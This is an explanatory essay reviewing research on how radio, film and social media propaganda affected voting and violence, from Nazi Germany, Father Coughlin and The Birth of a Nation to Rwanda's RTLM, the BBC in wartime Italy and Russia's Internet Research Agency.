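German radio at first carried very little politics. In 1923 and 1924 the postal service and private investors set up nine regional companies, which broadcast concerts, plays, lectures and the weather. A 1926 regulation banned political content, and the stations carried no campaign material in the 1928 election.

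That changed in 1929, when the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against Germany's First World War reparations. The government used radio to oppose the referendum and kept political programmes on the air afterwards. These programmes supported the government, and the stations almost always refused airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. Nazi speakers appeared three times before the election of July 1932, when the chancellor was trying to win the party over, and not at all before the election that November.

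In the second half of 1932 the government put the regional companies under the Interior Ministry and ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour". When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, he took over a national system that his opponents had just centralised. He spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March. Nazi officials made 28 appearances in all, compared with four in the previous ten years. The only other party they allowed on the air was their coalition partner.

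Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these two changes in content to measure what radio did to the Nazi vote. They worked in three steps:

1. They calculated how strong the radio signal was in each of more than 900 districts, from the position, frequency and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between.
2. They compared signal strength with the number of households that paid for a radio licence. A stronger signal brought in more subscribers only within a certain range, because below it reception was too poor and above it reception was already good. From this they predicted a subscription rate for every district.
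3. They compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with more and less radio, as the content of the broadcasts changed.

Their main equation, slightly simplified, is:

Vote(i, t) = β × Slant(t) × Exposure(i, t) + controls + district effect + election effect + error

Here i is a district and t is an election. Slant is 0 in 1928, when radio was apolitical, −1 from 1929 to 1932, when broadcasts were anti-Nazi, and 1 in 1933, when the Nazis controlled radio. The district effect covers anything permanent about a place, and the election effect covers anything that affected the whole country, such as the Depression. The estimated β is positive, meaning that radio helped whoever controlled it. Where the predicted subscription rate was 8.2 percentage points higher, the Nazi vote share was about one point lower when broadcasts were anti-Nazi and about one point higher once the Nazis controlled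 radio.

Adena and colleagues then estimated how the Nazis would have done without radio. In 1930, each extra percentage point of predicted radio subscriptions lowered the Nazi vote by about 0.217 points. The average district had a predicted subscription rate of 18.76 percent, so radio lowered the vote by about 4.1 points. Without it, the Nazis would have won about 22.3 percent instead of 18.2, not far behind the Social Democrats' 24.5. In March 1933, each extra point of subscriptions raised the Nazi vote by about 0.128 points, or about 2.9 points at the average rate of 22.83 percent. The Nazis won 43.9 percent, compared with an estimated 41.0 without radio.

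The estimate of 2.9 points for 1933 is based on the change in the vote since November 1932, when radio still opposed the Nazis. It therefore includes the effect of ending hostile broadcasts as well as that of starting friendly ones. The effect of five weeks of Nazi radio, compared with no political broadcasts, was probably smaller than 2.9 points.

Radio's effect on the Nazi vote is hard to isolate because districts with good reception were more urban than others, and most of Germany is too flat for researchers to rely only on differences in reception caused by hills. But the timing of the results supports an effect. Signal strength had no detectable link with the Nazi vote in 1928, before radio turned political. Stronger signals were then associated with a weaker Nazi performance in 1930 and a stronger one in 1933. The growth of the network can't explain this reversal, because the results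 hold when the signal is fixed at its level in any one year. Any other explanation would have to account for why the link reversed at the same time as the political slant of the broadcasts.

Nazi terror could explain part of the estimated effect of radio. Before the March election, the government arrested Communist leaders and Nazis attacked Social Democratic meetings. Terror that was equally bad everywhere would not affect the comparison between districts, but if it was worse where reception was good, some of the effect attributed to radio would be due to fear.

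Adena and colleagues put the persuasion rate at 36.8 percent for the pro-democratic broadcasts of 1930 and 9.8 percent for the Nazi broadcasts of 1933, assuming four voters listened for every radio subscription. The gap reflects more than the quality of the propaganda. Listeners could comply in 1930 by voting for any moderate party or staying at home, but in 1933 only by voting for the Nazis. The 1933 campaign was also shorter, and the Nazis aimed it mainly at poor workers, few of whom had a radio.

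Radio also seems to have helped the Nazi Party gain members. In 1932, the number of people who joined in a district had no clear link to the strength of its radio signal, but between February and May 1933 more people joined where the signal was stronger. Adena and colleagues attribute 58 percent of these new members to radio propaganda. They describe these members as persuaded, but joining a party that has just taken power is also a way to get a job or stay out of trouble. Broadcasts that showed the Nazis firmly in charge could have had a coordination effect, bringing in members without changing their beliefs.

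### Hitler's speeches

For most of the Nazis' rise, then, radio worked against them. Many people have credited their rise to Hitler's speeches instead. The authorities feared these speeches, and in 1925 Bavaria, Prussia and several other German states banned him from speaking in public. Between the end of the Bavarian ban in March 1927 and the election of March 1933, he made 455 public appearances. Total attendance was at least 4.5 million, counting people once for each speech they attended.

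Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, point out that Lazarsfeld, a refugee from Europe, began the Erie County study after seeing the apparent influence of Hitler's propaganda. An American presidential race was a poor place to look for such influence, because the two sides were fairly evenly matched. If campaigning ever wins large numbers of votes, Hitler's should have, because he campaigned far more than any of his rivals, used loudspeakers and aircraft, and had a reputation as a brilliant speaker.

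Hitler chose where to speak, favouring populous areas and, from 1932, places near an airfield, so simply comparing the places he visited with the rest would be misleading. Selb and Munzert used facts like these to estimate how likely he was to visit each county. They then paired counties near a speech with similar counties that he had been about equally likely to visit, and compared how the vote changed in each pair. They counted a county as visited if its centre was within ten kilometres of a speech, and left out counties just beyond that distance because people there might have travelled to hear him.

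Hitler's speeches made almost no difference. Most estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, measured as a share of eligible voters. The Nazi vote doubled between September 1930 and July 1932, but it rose slightly less in the counties Hitler visited than in matched counties he didn't visit. Larger crowds and repeated visits didn't clearly help either.

The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. President Paul von Hindenburg had almost won outright in the first round, and he limited the second campaign to six days by emergency decree. He hardly campaigned. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances around the country, up to five in a day. His vote rose by more than two million from the first round, and Selb and Munzert find that the speeches brought in some of those votes, though far too few to beat Hindenburg.

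Selb and Munzert describe this campaign as unusually short, intense and one-sided. Only the in-person campaigning was one-sided in this way, though, because Hindenburg was the only candidate allowed on the radio. The speeches may have worked because people voted within days, before the effect wore off. But when Selb and Munzert looked separately at speeches in the last weeks before each election, they found no clear evidence that recent ones worked better. This was also the only one of five elections with a positive result, so chance may have played a part.

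The method can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere. If a speech in Hamburg impressed newspaper readers in Munich, votes would have shifted in both cities. Selb and Munzert think this was a small problem before 1933, since most newspapers were local and the Nazis' own national paper sold few copies. It was a bigger problem in the last campaign, in March 1933, when people could hear Hitler on the radio without going to a rally. The finding for that election therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that radio won votes. The speeches may also have raised money or kept party members enthusiastic, which election results wouldn't show.

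### Father Coughlin

The American priest Charles Coughlin built his radio audience without government backing. He began broadcasting sermons from a parish near Detroit in 1926. When the Depression came, he turned to politics and blamed bankers and Communists for people's suffering. CBS dropped him in 1931, so he bought time from individual stations and formed his own network. In a Gallup poll of April 1938, 27.5 percent of Americans said they had listened to him regularly before the 1936 election, which would be more than 30 million people. Such answers tend to be too high, but his audience was certainly huge.

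Coughlin supported President Roosevelt at first and told listeners in 1933 that the choice was "Roosevelt or ruin". By 1936 he was calling Roosevelt a liar controlled by bankers and Communists, and had helped found the Union Party to run against him. Wang's *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* classifies every mention of Roosevelt in the scripts. About 66 percent were positive and none were negative in 1933, but by 1936 almost 80 percent were negative and none were positive.

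To find out whether the attacks on Roosevelt worked, Wang (2020), in *Technology, Media, and Political Change*, calculated how strong Coughlin's signal was in each county and how strong it would have been if the earth were perfectly smooth. Hills could give two counties equally far from a transmitter very different reception. Wang used only the differences caused by hills, and controlled for each county's own terrain, population and past votes. Of the 33 stations Coughlin used in 1936, 25 had already carried him in 1933, before he turned against Roosevelt, so he can't have picked those 25 for places where Roosevelt was becoming unpopular.

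Where Coughlin's radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was about 2.4 percentage points lower. Most of the votes Roosevelt lost went to the Republican candidate, and Wang's estimate of the gain for Coughlin's own party was too small to distinguish from zero. Coughlin was apparently much better at turning listeners against Roosevelt than at persuading them to vote for his own candidate.

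Wang's other checks mostly support the result. Coughlin's signal in 1936 had no clear link with how counties voted between 1920 and 1932. Signals from NBC and CBS stations that didn't carry him had no clear effect on Roosevelt's vote, so radio in general was not the cause. The main estimate leaves out the South, where Coughlin had no stations and few listeners. When Wang includes it, the effect falls to about 1.4 points and is less certain.

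Wang estimates a persuasion rate of about 28 percent. The calculation uses three numbers. A signal one standard deviation stronger lowered Roosevelt's vote by 2.4 points and raised the share of regular listeners by 12.1 points. Without Coughlin, according to Wang's model, 70.7 percent of voters in these counties would have chosen Roosevelt:

f = (0.024 / 0.121) × (1 / 0.707) ≈ 0.28

In other words, about 28 percent of the listeners who would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt voted against him.

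The estimate that Roosevelt would have won 70.7 percent of the vote in these counties without Coughlin looks too high. He won 58.4 percent, so the estimate implies that Coughlin reduced his share by more than 12 points. But about 30 percent of people in the region said they listened regularly, and if 28 percent of the Roosevelt supporters among them had changed sides, he would have lost only about 6 points. The persuasion rate hardly depends on this estimate, and would be about 31 percent if Roosevelt's vote without Coughlin had been 64 percent. The estimated effect of signal strength on listening matters much more. The poll recorded only which state people lived in, so Wang had to estimate that effect from differences between states and the effect on votes from differences between counties. If a stronger signal raised listening by twice as much as Wang estimated, the persuasion rate would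 be only 14 percent.

The results for later years are harder to interpret. Coughlin was off the air by the middle of 1940, but counties that had good reception of his broadcasts in 1936 turned even further from Roosevelt in 1944, by about 3.4 points. Perhaps people who had once broken with Roosevelt found it easier to do so again. Counties with good reception may also have differed from the others in some other way that affected their votes, which would make the 1936 figure a little less certain too.

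By the late 1930s Coughlin was openly antisemitic and was defending pro-Nazi groups. In 1940, cities where his radio signal was one standard deviation stronger were about nine percentage points more likely to have a branch of one such group, the German-American Bund. These cities had been no more likely to have a branch of the Bund's predecessor in 1934, which makes it more plausible that Coughlin contributed to the difference. But a few committed people can found a branch, so its presence is weak evidence of opinion in the city as a whole.

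### One-sidedness and prior belief

The German results fit the view that radio's political effect depends on who controls it. Radio helped the government while the government controlled it, and it helped the Nazis within weeks of their taking over. Adena and colleagues conclude that keeping extremists off the air can protect a weak democracy. But relying on this is risky, because Hitler gained control of the system that had kept him off the air as soon as he took office.

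Coughlin's success is harder to explain on that view. His listeners could also hear Roosevelt, an excellent broadcaster, whenever he spoke, yet Coughlin's persuasion rate is about three times the rate for Nazi radio in March 1933. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Coughlin's counts only regular listeners and the Nazi one counts everyone assumed to share a radio. But Coughlin didn't need a monopoly. Regular listeners had heard him for years, and he had praised Roosevelt before attacking him, which may have made him more believable than an ordinary opponent. Most people who heard a campaign speech by Hitler had no such relationship with him, unless they already supported him.

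In one of the army's experiments, the psychologists wrote two versions of a radio talk arguing that the war against Japan would be long. One version gave only the arguments for this view, and the other also mentioned arguments against it. Among men who had started out disagreeing, the two-sided version changed more minds. It also worked better on better-educated men, whatever they had thought before. It did worst with less-educated men who already agreed, and may have weakened their belief slightly. One-sided propaganda may therefore work well for keeping supporters loyal but poorly for winning over opponents who know the other side's case, though this matters less to a government that controls every station.

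Coughlin's broadcasts also had more effect on a friendly audience. In the quarter of counties with the most Catholics, a signal one standard deviation stronger reduced Roosevelt's vote share by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 elsewhere. More than 60 percent of Catholics told Gallup in 1938 that they approved of what Coughlin said. They may have already agreed with him or been more willing to believe a priest, but the election results can't distinguish between these explanations.

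The clearest evidence on prior belief comes from Nazi Germany in the later 1930s. Free elections had ended, so Adena and colleagues inferred opinion from the number of antisemitic letters people in each city sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938, and from the number of Jews deported from each city before the mass deportations began in 1942. Most of the early deportations began when neighbours denounced someone to the police. Cities where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger had 22 percent more letters and 21 percent more deportations. Radio had no clear effect on whether a city's synagogue was attacked in the pogrom of November 1938, probably because party officials organised those attacks.

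The effects behind these averages differed greatly between cities. During the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, people in many German towns accused the Jews of causing the plague and murdered them, while other towns with Jewish communities had no such pogrom. Earlier research had found that the towns with pogroms were still more antisemitic in the twentieth century, so Adena and colleagues used the pogroms as a sign of long-standing prejudice. Nazi radio increased letters and deportations by much more than average in cities with a medieval pogrom. It reduced both in the other cities, where a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 45 percent fewer letters and 28 percent fewer deportations.

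Adena and colleagues suggest that people who knew the propaganda about Jews was false concluded that the government was worse than they had thought. Some may then have been less willing to denounce anyone, or more willing to hide Jews. If so, the broadcasts did change opinions, but by turning people against the government. A coordination effect can't easily explain this, because broadcasts that showed people they could safely denounce their neighbours should not have made denunciations rarer anywhere.

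The main weakness of this evidence is that it uses a massacre in 1349 as a measure of opinions in 1937. Towns without a pogrom may have differed in other ways, such as how much they traded with outsiders. Jews who heard the broadcasts in those towns might also have left Germany sooner, which would reduce deportations, though it wouldn't explain the missing letters. But two other measures point in a similar direction. Nazi radio had a larger effect where more people had voted for an antisemitic party in 1924, and in the quarter of places where that party had been weakest, Adena and colleagues usually detected no effect. The effect was also about twice the average in places with unusually unequal landholdings, where they think the Depression had left people more anxious and easier to persuade.

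## Did film and radio propaganda move people to violence?

Nazi radio encouraged people in some towns to denounce Jews, but researchers disagree about how propaganda contributes to such violence. It might persuade people to hate a group they didn't hate before, or it might help people who already hate that group coordinate their actions.

If propaganda persuades people, its effects should appear in surveys and votes as well as in attacks, and should outlast the message. If it helps people coordinate, its effects should appear quickly, fade when the message stops, and depend on how many people already share the hatred. How long an effect lasts can be misleading, though, because anger at a film can fade within days and a group that people form after seeing one can last for decades.

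### *The Birth of a Nation* and lynching

D. W. Griffith's silent film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) follows two white families through the American Civil War and its aftermath. It portrays Black men as sexual predators and the Ku Klux Klan as heroes who rescue a white woman. The real Klan, a secret organisation that had terrorised Black political leaders and their white allies in the South, had broken up in the 1870s. About 10 million Americans, roughly a fifth of white adults, saw the film in its first two years. The film is borderline propaganda because its distributors mainly wanted to sell tickets, and in their advertisements they promised 3,000 horses and did not mention race.

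Ang's study *The Birth of a Nation*, which has the same title as the film, used the film's slow spread to measure its effects. The film ran for three hours and needed two projectors and a full orchestra, so companies of 50 to 100 people toured with it from town to town, like a Broadway play. By the end of 1919 they had reached 621 counties. Some towns waited years for it, mostly because they were small, remote or had few large theatres. Ang could therefore compare the same county before and after the film arrived, using other counties in the same state at the same time to account for wider changes.

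In the month after the film arrived, a county was about four times as likely as usual to have a lynching. But lynchings were rare, so this amounts to only an estimated three or four extra lynchings across all 621 counties in that month. By the usual calculation, chance would produce a result this large about 6 times in 100. The evidence on race riots is weaker still. In the year after the film arrived, only 15 of the counties had a lynching or a race riot.

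Ang shuffled the arrival dates at random 500 times, and only two of the shuffles produced as large an increase in lynchings, which makes chance a less likely explanation. *Mickey*, a 1918 comedy that sold far more tickets, had no such effect, so the violence didn't come from crowds and excitement alone.

Among counties that showed the film, those where violence followed were more often in the South and had larger Black populations and more past racial violence. Ang takes this as a sign that the film helped existing racists act together. The speed of the effect fits that explanation, but an emotional reaction to the film would have been just as fast. An emotional reaction could also explain violence that took no coordination. In Indiana, for example, a white man reportedly shot a 15-year-old Black student right after leaving the cinema.

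### The film and the new Klan

On Thanksgiving Day 1915 a preacher named William Simmons founded a second Klan by burning a cross on Stone Mountain in Georgia. *The Birth of a Nation* was due to open in nearby Atlanta the following week, and Simmons placed recruiting advertisements next to the showtimes. The first Klan had never burned crosses. The new Klan copied the practice from the film, along with the white robes.

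Because there was no Klan before the film, Ang couldn't compare its strength before and after, and instead compared counties that had a theatre in 1914 with counties that didn't. A theatre made a county much more likely to get the film, but none of these theatres had been built to show it. If theatres had no other connection with the Klan, any difference in Klan chapters between these counties must come from the film.

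By 1930, 56 percent of the counties that had shown the film had at some point had a Klan chapter, compared with 25 percent of the others. Using the theatres, Ang estimates that the film raised the chance of a chapter by 66 percentage points, about twice the raw gap. The raw gap may understate the effect partly because distributors preferred wealthy towns, while the Klan recruited mostly lower-middle-class men. Newspaper archives also miss some screenings, which makes the raw gap too small. But 66 points may be too high, because the same method gives 101 points for counties with low church membership, and a probability can't rise by more than 100. A simpler estimate that doesn't use the theatres is smaller but still clearly positive, and Ang suggests the truth may lie between the two.

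Evidence from Kansas supports the assumption about theatres. The state's governor, Arthur Capper, kept the film out until the mid-1920s because he feared it would "excite racial prejudice". If theatres had helped the Klan in some other way, such as by showing other racist films, Kansas counties with a theatre should still have been more likely to get a chapter, but they weren't. One state has too few counties to rule out a modest link. However, theatres that opened in other states after 1918, mostly too late for the film's tour, didn't predict Klan chapters either.

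The Klan also seems not to have needed the film in Kansas. People there could not see it, but Klan membership was 50 to 100 percent higher than in neighbouring Nebraska and Missouri, where they could. At the end of 1919, when the film's tour was over, the Klan had only five known chapters. It set up a recruiting department in June 1920 and had 1,047 chapters by 1925. The film may have made the Klan attractive, but it took organised recruiters to turn that appeal into membership. Ang estimates that about a million men joined because of the film.

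The film seems to have had little effect on voting, since Ang found no clear change in support for the Democrats, then the more racially conservative party. This counts against mass persuasion, but people who were already racist might have become more extreme with little effect on election results. Surveys from the 1970s suggest such a shift. In counties that had shown the film, more people had extremely negative feelings about Black Americans and fewer had mildly negative or neutral ones. Those surveys came more than 50 years later, though, so they may reflect decades of Klan activity more than the film.

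### A common enemy

Better evidence that *The Birth of a Nation* persuaded viewers comes from people who did not join mobs. *Reconciliation Narratives* (Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, 2021) examines how the film affected relations between white Northerners and white Southerners, many of whom still resented each other 50 years after the Civil War. The film presents them as natural allies, and one of its title cards describes the former enemies as united "in common defence of their Aryan birthright".

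Distributors might have sent the film to places where attitudes were already changing, so Esposito and colleagues predicted its route from that of *The Million Dollar Mystery*, a nonpolitical film released 231 days earlier. They searched 25 million newspaper pages, navy enlistment records and the names of newborn babies. After the film arrived, local newspapers used more patriotic and less divisive language, and more men joined the navy. Northern parents became more likely to choose names associated with the South, and Southern parents became more likely to choose names associated with the North.

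Discrimination against Black Americans also increased, both in newspapers and in the labour market. Esposito and colleagues estimate that this increase accounts for 55 percent of the film's effect on reconciliation, because a shared enemy brought the two sides together. That percentage is much less certain than the changes themselves, since estimating it requires separating two trends that the film set off at the same time.

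Coordination can't easily explain the baby names, because parents can choose a name whatever other people do. So the film apparently changed how some white Americans saw their former enemies. The lynchings are better evidence of coordination, and the Klan's growth could have come from either coordination or changed attitudes.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

The Rwandan radio station RTLM openly called for killing. Rwanda's Hutu majority had dominated the government since independence in 1962, and about 10 percent of the population was Tutsi. In 1990 a rebel army of Tutsi refugees invaded from Uganda. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the plane of the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana, and Hutu extremists took over the government within days. In about three months, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsis, around three-quarters of those in the country.

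Hutu hardliners had launched Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines, or RTLM, in July 1993. It broadcast popular music, gossip and phone-in shows, and soon became the country's favourite station. The morning after the president's death, state radio reportedly played only classical music while RTLM reported the news. RTLM's presenters called Tutsis "inyenzi", or cockroaches, and said Hutus had to kill them in self-defence. During the genocide they told listeners where to find particular people and read out the number plates of cars people were trying to escape in. An international court later convicted the station's founders.

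The presenters also made it clear that nobody would punish Hutus for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that Hutus who refused to help would count as accomplices of the enemy. Soldiers and militias did kill thousands of moderate Hutus, so even a listener who felt no hatred could conclude that joining in was safer than staying at home.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, measured the station's effect with the help of Rwanda's hills, which let its signal into some villages and kept it out of others nearby. For each of 1,065 villages, he calculated what share of the area could receive RTLM. To measure participation in the genocide, he used the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for violence as part of a militia or other organised group and about 433,000 for acts as individuals. His main equation, slightly simplified, is:

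log(people prosecuted) = β × coverage + controls + commune effect + error

Coverage runs from 0 to 1. The commune effect limits the comparison to villages in the same commune, a district of about ten villages. The controls include altitude and distance from the transmitter because RTLM's founders could choose where to put their transmitters. With those held constant, differences in coverage come from hills that block the signal, which the founders could not control.

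The estimated β is between 0.48 and 0.53. Because the equation uses logarithms, full coverage multiplies the number of people prosecuted by about 1.6 to 1.7, compared with no coverage. Few villages had close to full coverage, so the actual differences between villages were smaller. A village with coverage one standard deviation higher had 12 to 13 percent more people prosecuted.

Militia violence also spread to villages that couldn't hear RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott found that more people took part in it where villages within ten kilometres had good reception, even if their own village had none. He found no such spillover for individual violence. Interviews with killers suggest that militia violence spread because militia members travelled to neighbouring hills to join bigger attacks and pressured local men to take part.

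Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 percent of the total, to RTLM. The station accounts for an estimated 6.5 percent of individual violence and 29 percent of militia violence. About 16,000 people joined in militia violence because of broadcasts to neighbouring villages, and only about 6,000 because of broadcasts to their own.

The number of people prosecuted is an imperfect measure of violence, because some villages may have had more surviving witnesses or courts that prosecuted more readily. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore also used a household survey from 1999 and 2000. Mothers who had lived in villages with better RTLM reception during the genocide had lost more of their children, especially sons, which fits the killers' mostly targeting men and boys. Reception of state radio, which was much less extreme, had no clear effect on violence, so the content of RTLM's broadcasts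 probably mattered, not simply having a radio signal.

RTLM's effect was weaker where more Hutu heads of household had been to primary school. Schooling might have made people more critical, or it might have enabled them to read the independent newspapers, of which there were at least 30. If newspapers were the reason, RTLM was most dangerous where people had no other source of news. That would fit the view that propaganda's effect depends on who controls the medium.

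### Timing, reach and listening

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus challenges the popular image of the Rwandan station RTLM as a "radio machete" that turned ordinary listeners into killers. The genocide was nationwide, but Straus argues that the station's signal missed large parts of the country. The killing also began at different times in different regions, and none of his four guesses at RTLM's coverage matched that pattern. Most of the killing took place in April, but the most violent broadcasts that survive date from mid-May or later.

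RTLM's limited reach is a good objection to the claim that the station caused the whole genocide, but Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that it caused only 10 percent of the participation. His method depends on the patchy signal, because he compared villages with better and worse reception.

The evidence on timing is thin. Straus had transcripts of 34 broadcasts, and only four definitely came from the weeks when most of the killing took place. His test of where the violence began also relied on rough maps of the signal. One map was based on a technician's court testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the one in Kigali, the capital, but according to Yanagizawa-Drott's government data, it was ten times as powerful. A later study of Rwanda's communes found that killing did start earlier where RTLM had better coverage.

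Straus's strongest evidence comes from his survey of 210 convicted perpetrators. He asked whether the radio had led them to take part in the attacks, and about 85 percent of those who answered said no. Nobody named radio as the main reason. Most said that a local official, another prominent person or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face. Prisoners may not tell the truth about their motives, but these men had little reason to protect RTLM, since blaming the radio would have made them look less guilty. But one perpetrator whom Straus interviewed said that without the radio people "would not have gone into the attacks". Yanagizawa (2009), an early draft of the study of RTLM, opens with this quotation, but the survey suggests that it was a minority view.

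The survey and the estimate of 10 percent are compatible. A man whom a militia leader recruited at a bar would truthfully say that radio had nothing to do with it, even if the leader had acted because of RTLM. Straus found that the perpetrators who said radio had incited them were more violent and more often leaders. Other perpetrators told him that the broadcasts were meant for the authorities. He concludes that RTLM helped hardliners coordinate and showed everyone else who was in charge. He admits that the causation may partly run the other way, since the most violent men may have chosen to listen to RTLM. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) restates his argument and still concludes that radio had only "marginal and conditional effects".

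Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, raises a different objection, that a village's radio reception doesn't show how much its people listened. In half of the villages, RTLM reached no more than about a tenth of the area. But people in Rwanda listened in bars, at markets and in each other's homes, and many may have carried radios to hillside fields where reception was better. One militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. Listening may therefore have differed much less between villages than the signal did.

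If this objection is right, the estimate is less precise, but not clearly too high. Random errors in Yanagizawa-Drott's measure of listening would usually make the radio's effect look smaller than it was. Errors would produce a false effect only if they were linked to violence in some other way. Danning suggests that terrain may have created such a link by influencing both where people lived and how well they could hear RTLM, but has no direct evidence that this distorted the results.

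Danning also tested whether a village's RTLM coverage helps predict how many people took part. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages and used it to predict the rest, repeating this with 100 random divisions of the data. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more participants 64.4 percent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 percent without them. A real effect can fail this test if it is small compared with the other differences between villages, and a difference of 12 percent may well be that small. But the result does rule out a close match between where RTLM could be heard and where the killing took place.

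The spillovers are the least certain part of the estimate. Yanagizawa-Drott's margin of error includes an effect only about a quarter as large as his central figure. A study that compared whole communes found no link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing, though large spillovers between villages should have shown up there too. RTLM probably increased the violence, and Danning accepts that it helped coordinate some killings, but the figure of "about 51,000 people" is more precise than the evidence supports.

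### The BBC and the Italian resistance

People can use radio to coordinate violence against a murderous government as well as for one. From September 1943 German troops occupied much of Italy with the support of Italian fascists, and tens of thousands of partisans fought them in small, scattered groups. The BBC's Italian service, which Italians called Radio Londra, broadcast news and encouragement to the public. It also read out coded messages, such as "The hen laid an egg", to let the partisans know, for example, where the Allies would drop weapons or which areas they were about to bomb.

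In *War of the Waves*, Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020) used a natural experiment to measure the effect of these broadcasts. The BBC's signal reached Italy at night by bouncing off a layer of charged particles in the upper atmosphere. Sunspots, which are dark patches on the sun, are a sign of solar activity that disturbs this layer, so reception varied from month to month, and by different amounts in different towns. Neither the BBC nor the partisans could control this variation.

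No record shows how active the partisans were in each town, so Gagliarducci and colleagues counted violent reprisals by the Germans and fascists instead. When a town's BBC signal was one standard deviation stronger, the number of reprisals rose by almost three times the monthly average. This measure is indirect, because an occupier can also become more brutal without any increase in resistance, though it isn't obvious why that would have happened when the BBC signal was stronger.

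Most of the results suggest that the BBC coordinated the partisans. BBC reception in earlier months made no difference, whereas broadcasts that inspired people to resist should still have had some effect a month later. Bocconi University reports that this settled the question for Guido Tabellini, one of the study's authors. The BBC's effect was also stronger shortly before the Allies liberated a nearby city, when partisan attacks were most useful to them. It was weaker while the Allies were bombing fixed German targets, presumably because the BBC had warned partisans to keep away. Fascist radio and the Allies' own stations in southern Italy, which mainly broadcast propaganda, had no detectable effect. Towns with better BBC reception during the war voted no differently in 1946.

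The study is less suited to detecting slow persuasion. The BBC had been broadcasting in Italian since 1939, and by 1943 it may already have won over most of the people it could. If so, one month of good or bad reception would have changed few opinions, even if years of listening had persuaded many people.

### Why violence can need few converts

Persuading someone to kill is surely much harder than persuading someone to switch parties, but a lynching takes only a few dozen people, far fewer than it takes to win an election. If a message won over one person in 800, the rate that Kalla and Broockman estimated for campaign contact in American general elections, it would win over 100 people in a city of 80,000. That many votes will rarely change who wins, but 100 people are more than enough for a mob.

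Coordination can produce violence without changing anyone's views. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how in 1978 with a model of riots. Suppose a town has 100 men who would all like to attack a minority. One would do it alone, one would join if he saw one other man attack, one would join if he saw two, and so on up to a man who would join only if he saw 99. The first man attacks, the second joins him, and soon all 100 are taking part. A second town is identical, except that the man who needed to see one attacker now needs to see two. The first man attacks, but nobody joins him.

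A survey would find almost no difference between these towns. Yet a broadcast that made one man in the second town slightly bolder could turn a single attack into a massacre. Real crowds are less orderly, but RTLM's effect on militias seems somewhat similar. Militia violence barely changed at low levels of coverage and rose sharply once most of a village could hear the station, although the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this. Studies of average opinion can miss such effects completely, which also makes it harder to judge what Facebook contributed to the violence in Myanmar.

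A small influence from film or radio has large effects only where most of the other conditions for violence already exist. The Klan had paid recruiters and a large public that shared its prejudices, and the Italian partisans had weapons and Allied support. In Rwanda, the government provided most of these conditions. It was fighting a civil war, its local officials organised the attacks, and it let the killers keep what they stole, so the radio station RTLM could truthfully tell its listeners that nobody would stop them.

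## Did the internet make propaganda more effective?

Father Coughlin needed radio stations that would carry him. Online, anyone can publish to the world for almost nothing, and the hard part is getting attention. Social media platforms decide which posts each user sees first, mostly by predicting which ones that user will click on, share or comment on. A post from an unknown account can therefore reach many people if it makes them angry enough to react.

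The internet also makes it easier for a foreign state's propagandists to pose as locals. In 1940, Germany ran a radio station that pretended to be British, but listeners couldn't talk to the broadcasters. A Russian posing as an American on Facebook can answer comments, make friends and invite people to a demonstration. When real users share the posts, their friends receive the propaganda from someone they know.

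### Russia's Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin funded and directed. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), about 400 people worked there in 2015, in 12-hour shifts. One of them, Ludmila Savchuk, had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and at least 150 comments on colleagues' posts each shift. Managers gave employees the day's topics and the conclusions readers were meant to reach.

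By April 2014 the agency had a department focused on the United States, which grew to more than 80 people. Two employees toured the country that June to gather material. Others posed as Americans and asked real activists for advice. They learned from a group in Texas to concentrate on "purple states", where either party can win.

Most of the agency's posts had little to do with the election. A Facebook page called "Army of Jesus", with more than 216,000 followers, published religious messages for days. On 1 November 2016 it claimed that Hillary Clinton had approved removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance, and the next day it returned to religious messages. Only about 7 percent of the agency's Facebook posts named Clinton or Donald Trump, but before the election none of its political content supported Clinton. The agency targeted Black Americans more than any other group, and told many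 of them that voting was pointless.

The agency also brought people onto the streets. In May 2016 it used one Facebook page to call a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and another to call a demonstration defending Islam at the same place and time. People came to both and shouted at each other. The agency spent $200 promoting the two events.

Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million Americans encountered the agency's posts between 2015 and 2017, including people who may have scrolled past a single post. Users liked, shared or commented on the agency's Facebook posts about 76 million times, but Americans reacted to election material on Facebook nearly nine billion times during the campaign. Even if all the reactions to the agency's posts had been about the election, they would have made up less than 1 percent of that total.

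One employee later described opening champagne when the election result came in and saying, "We made America great." Like Goebbels's claims about the power of radio, this is a propagandist's account of their own influence, so it is weak evidence that the propaganda worked.

### Who saw the posts, and what changed

The finding that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposure comes from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, by Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023). The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. They also collected about 1.2 billion posts from all the accounts these people followed, and picked out the posts that Twitter had traced to the agency.

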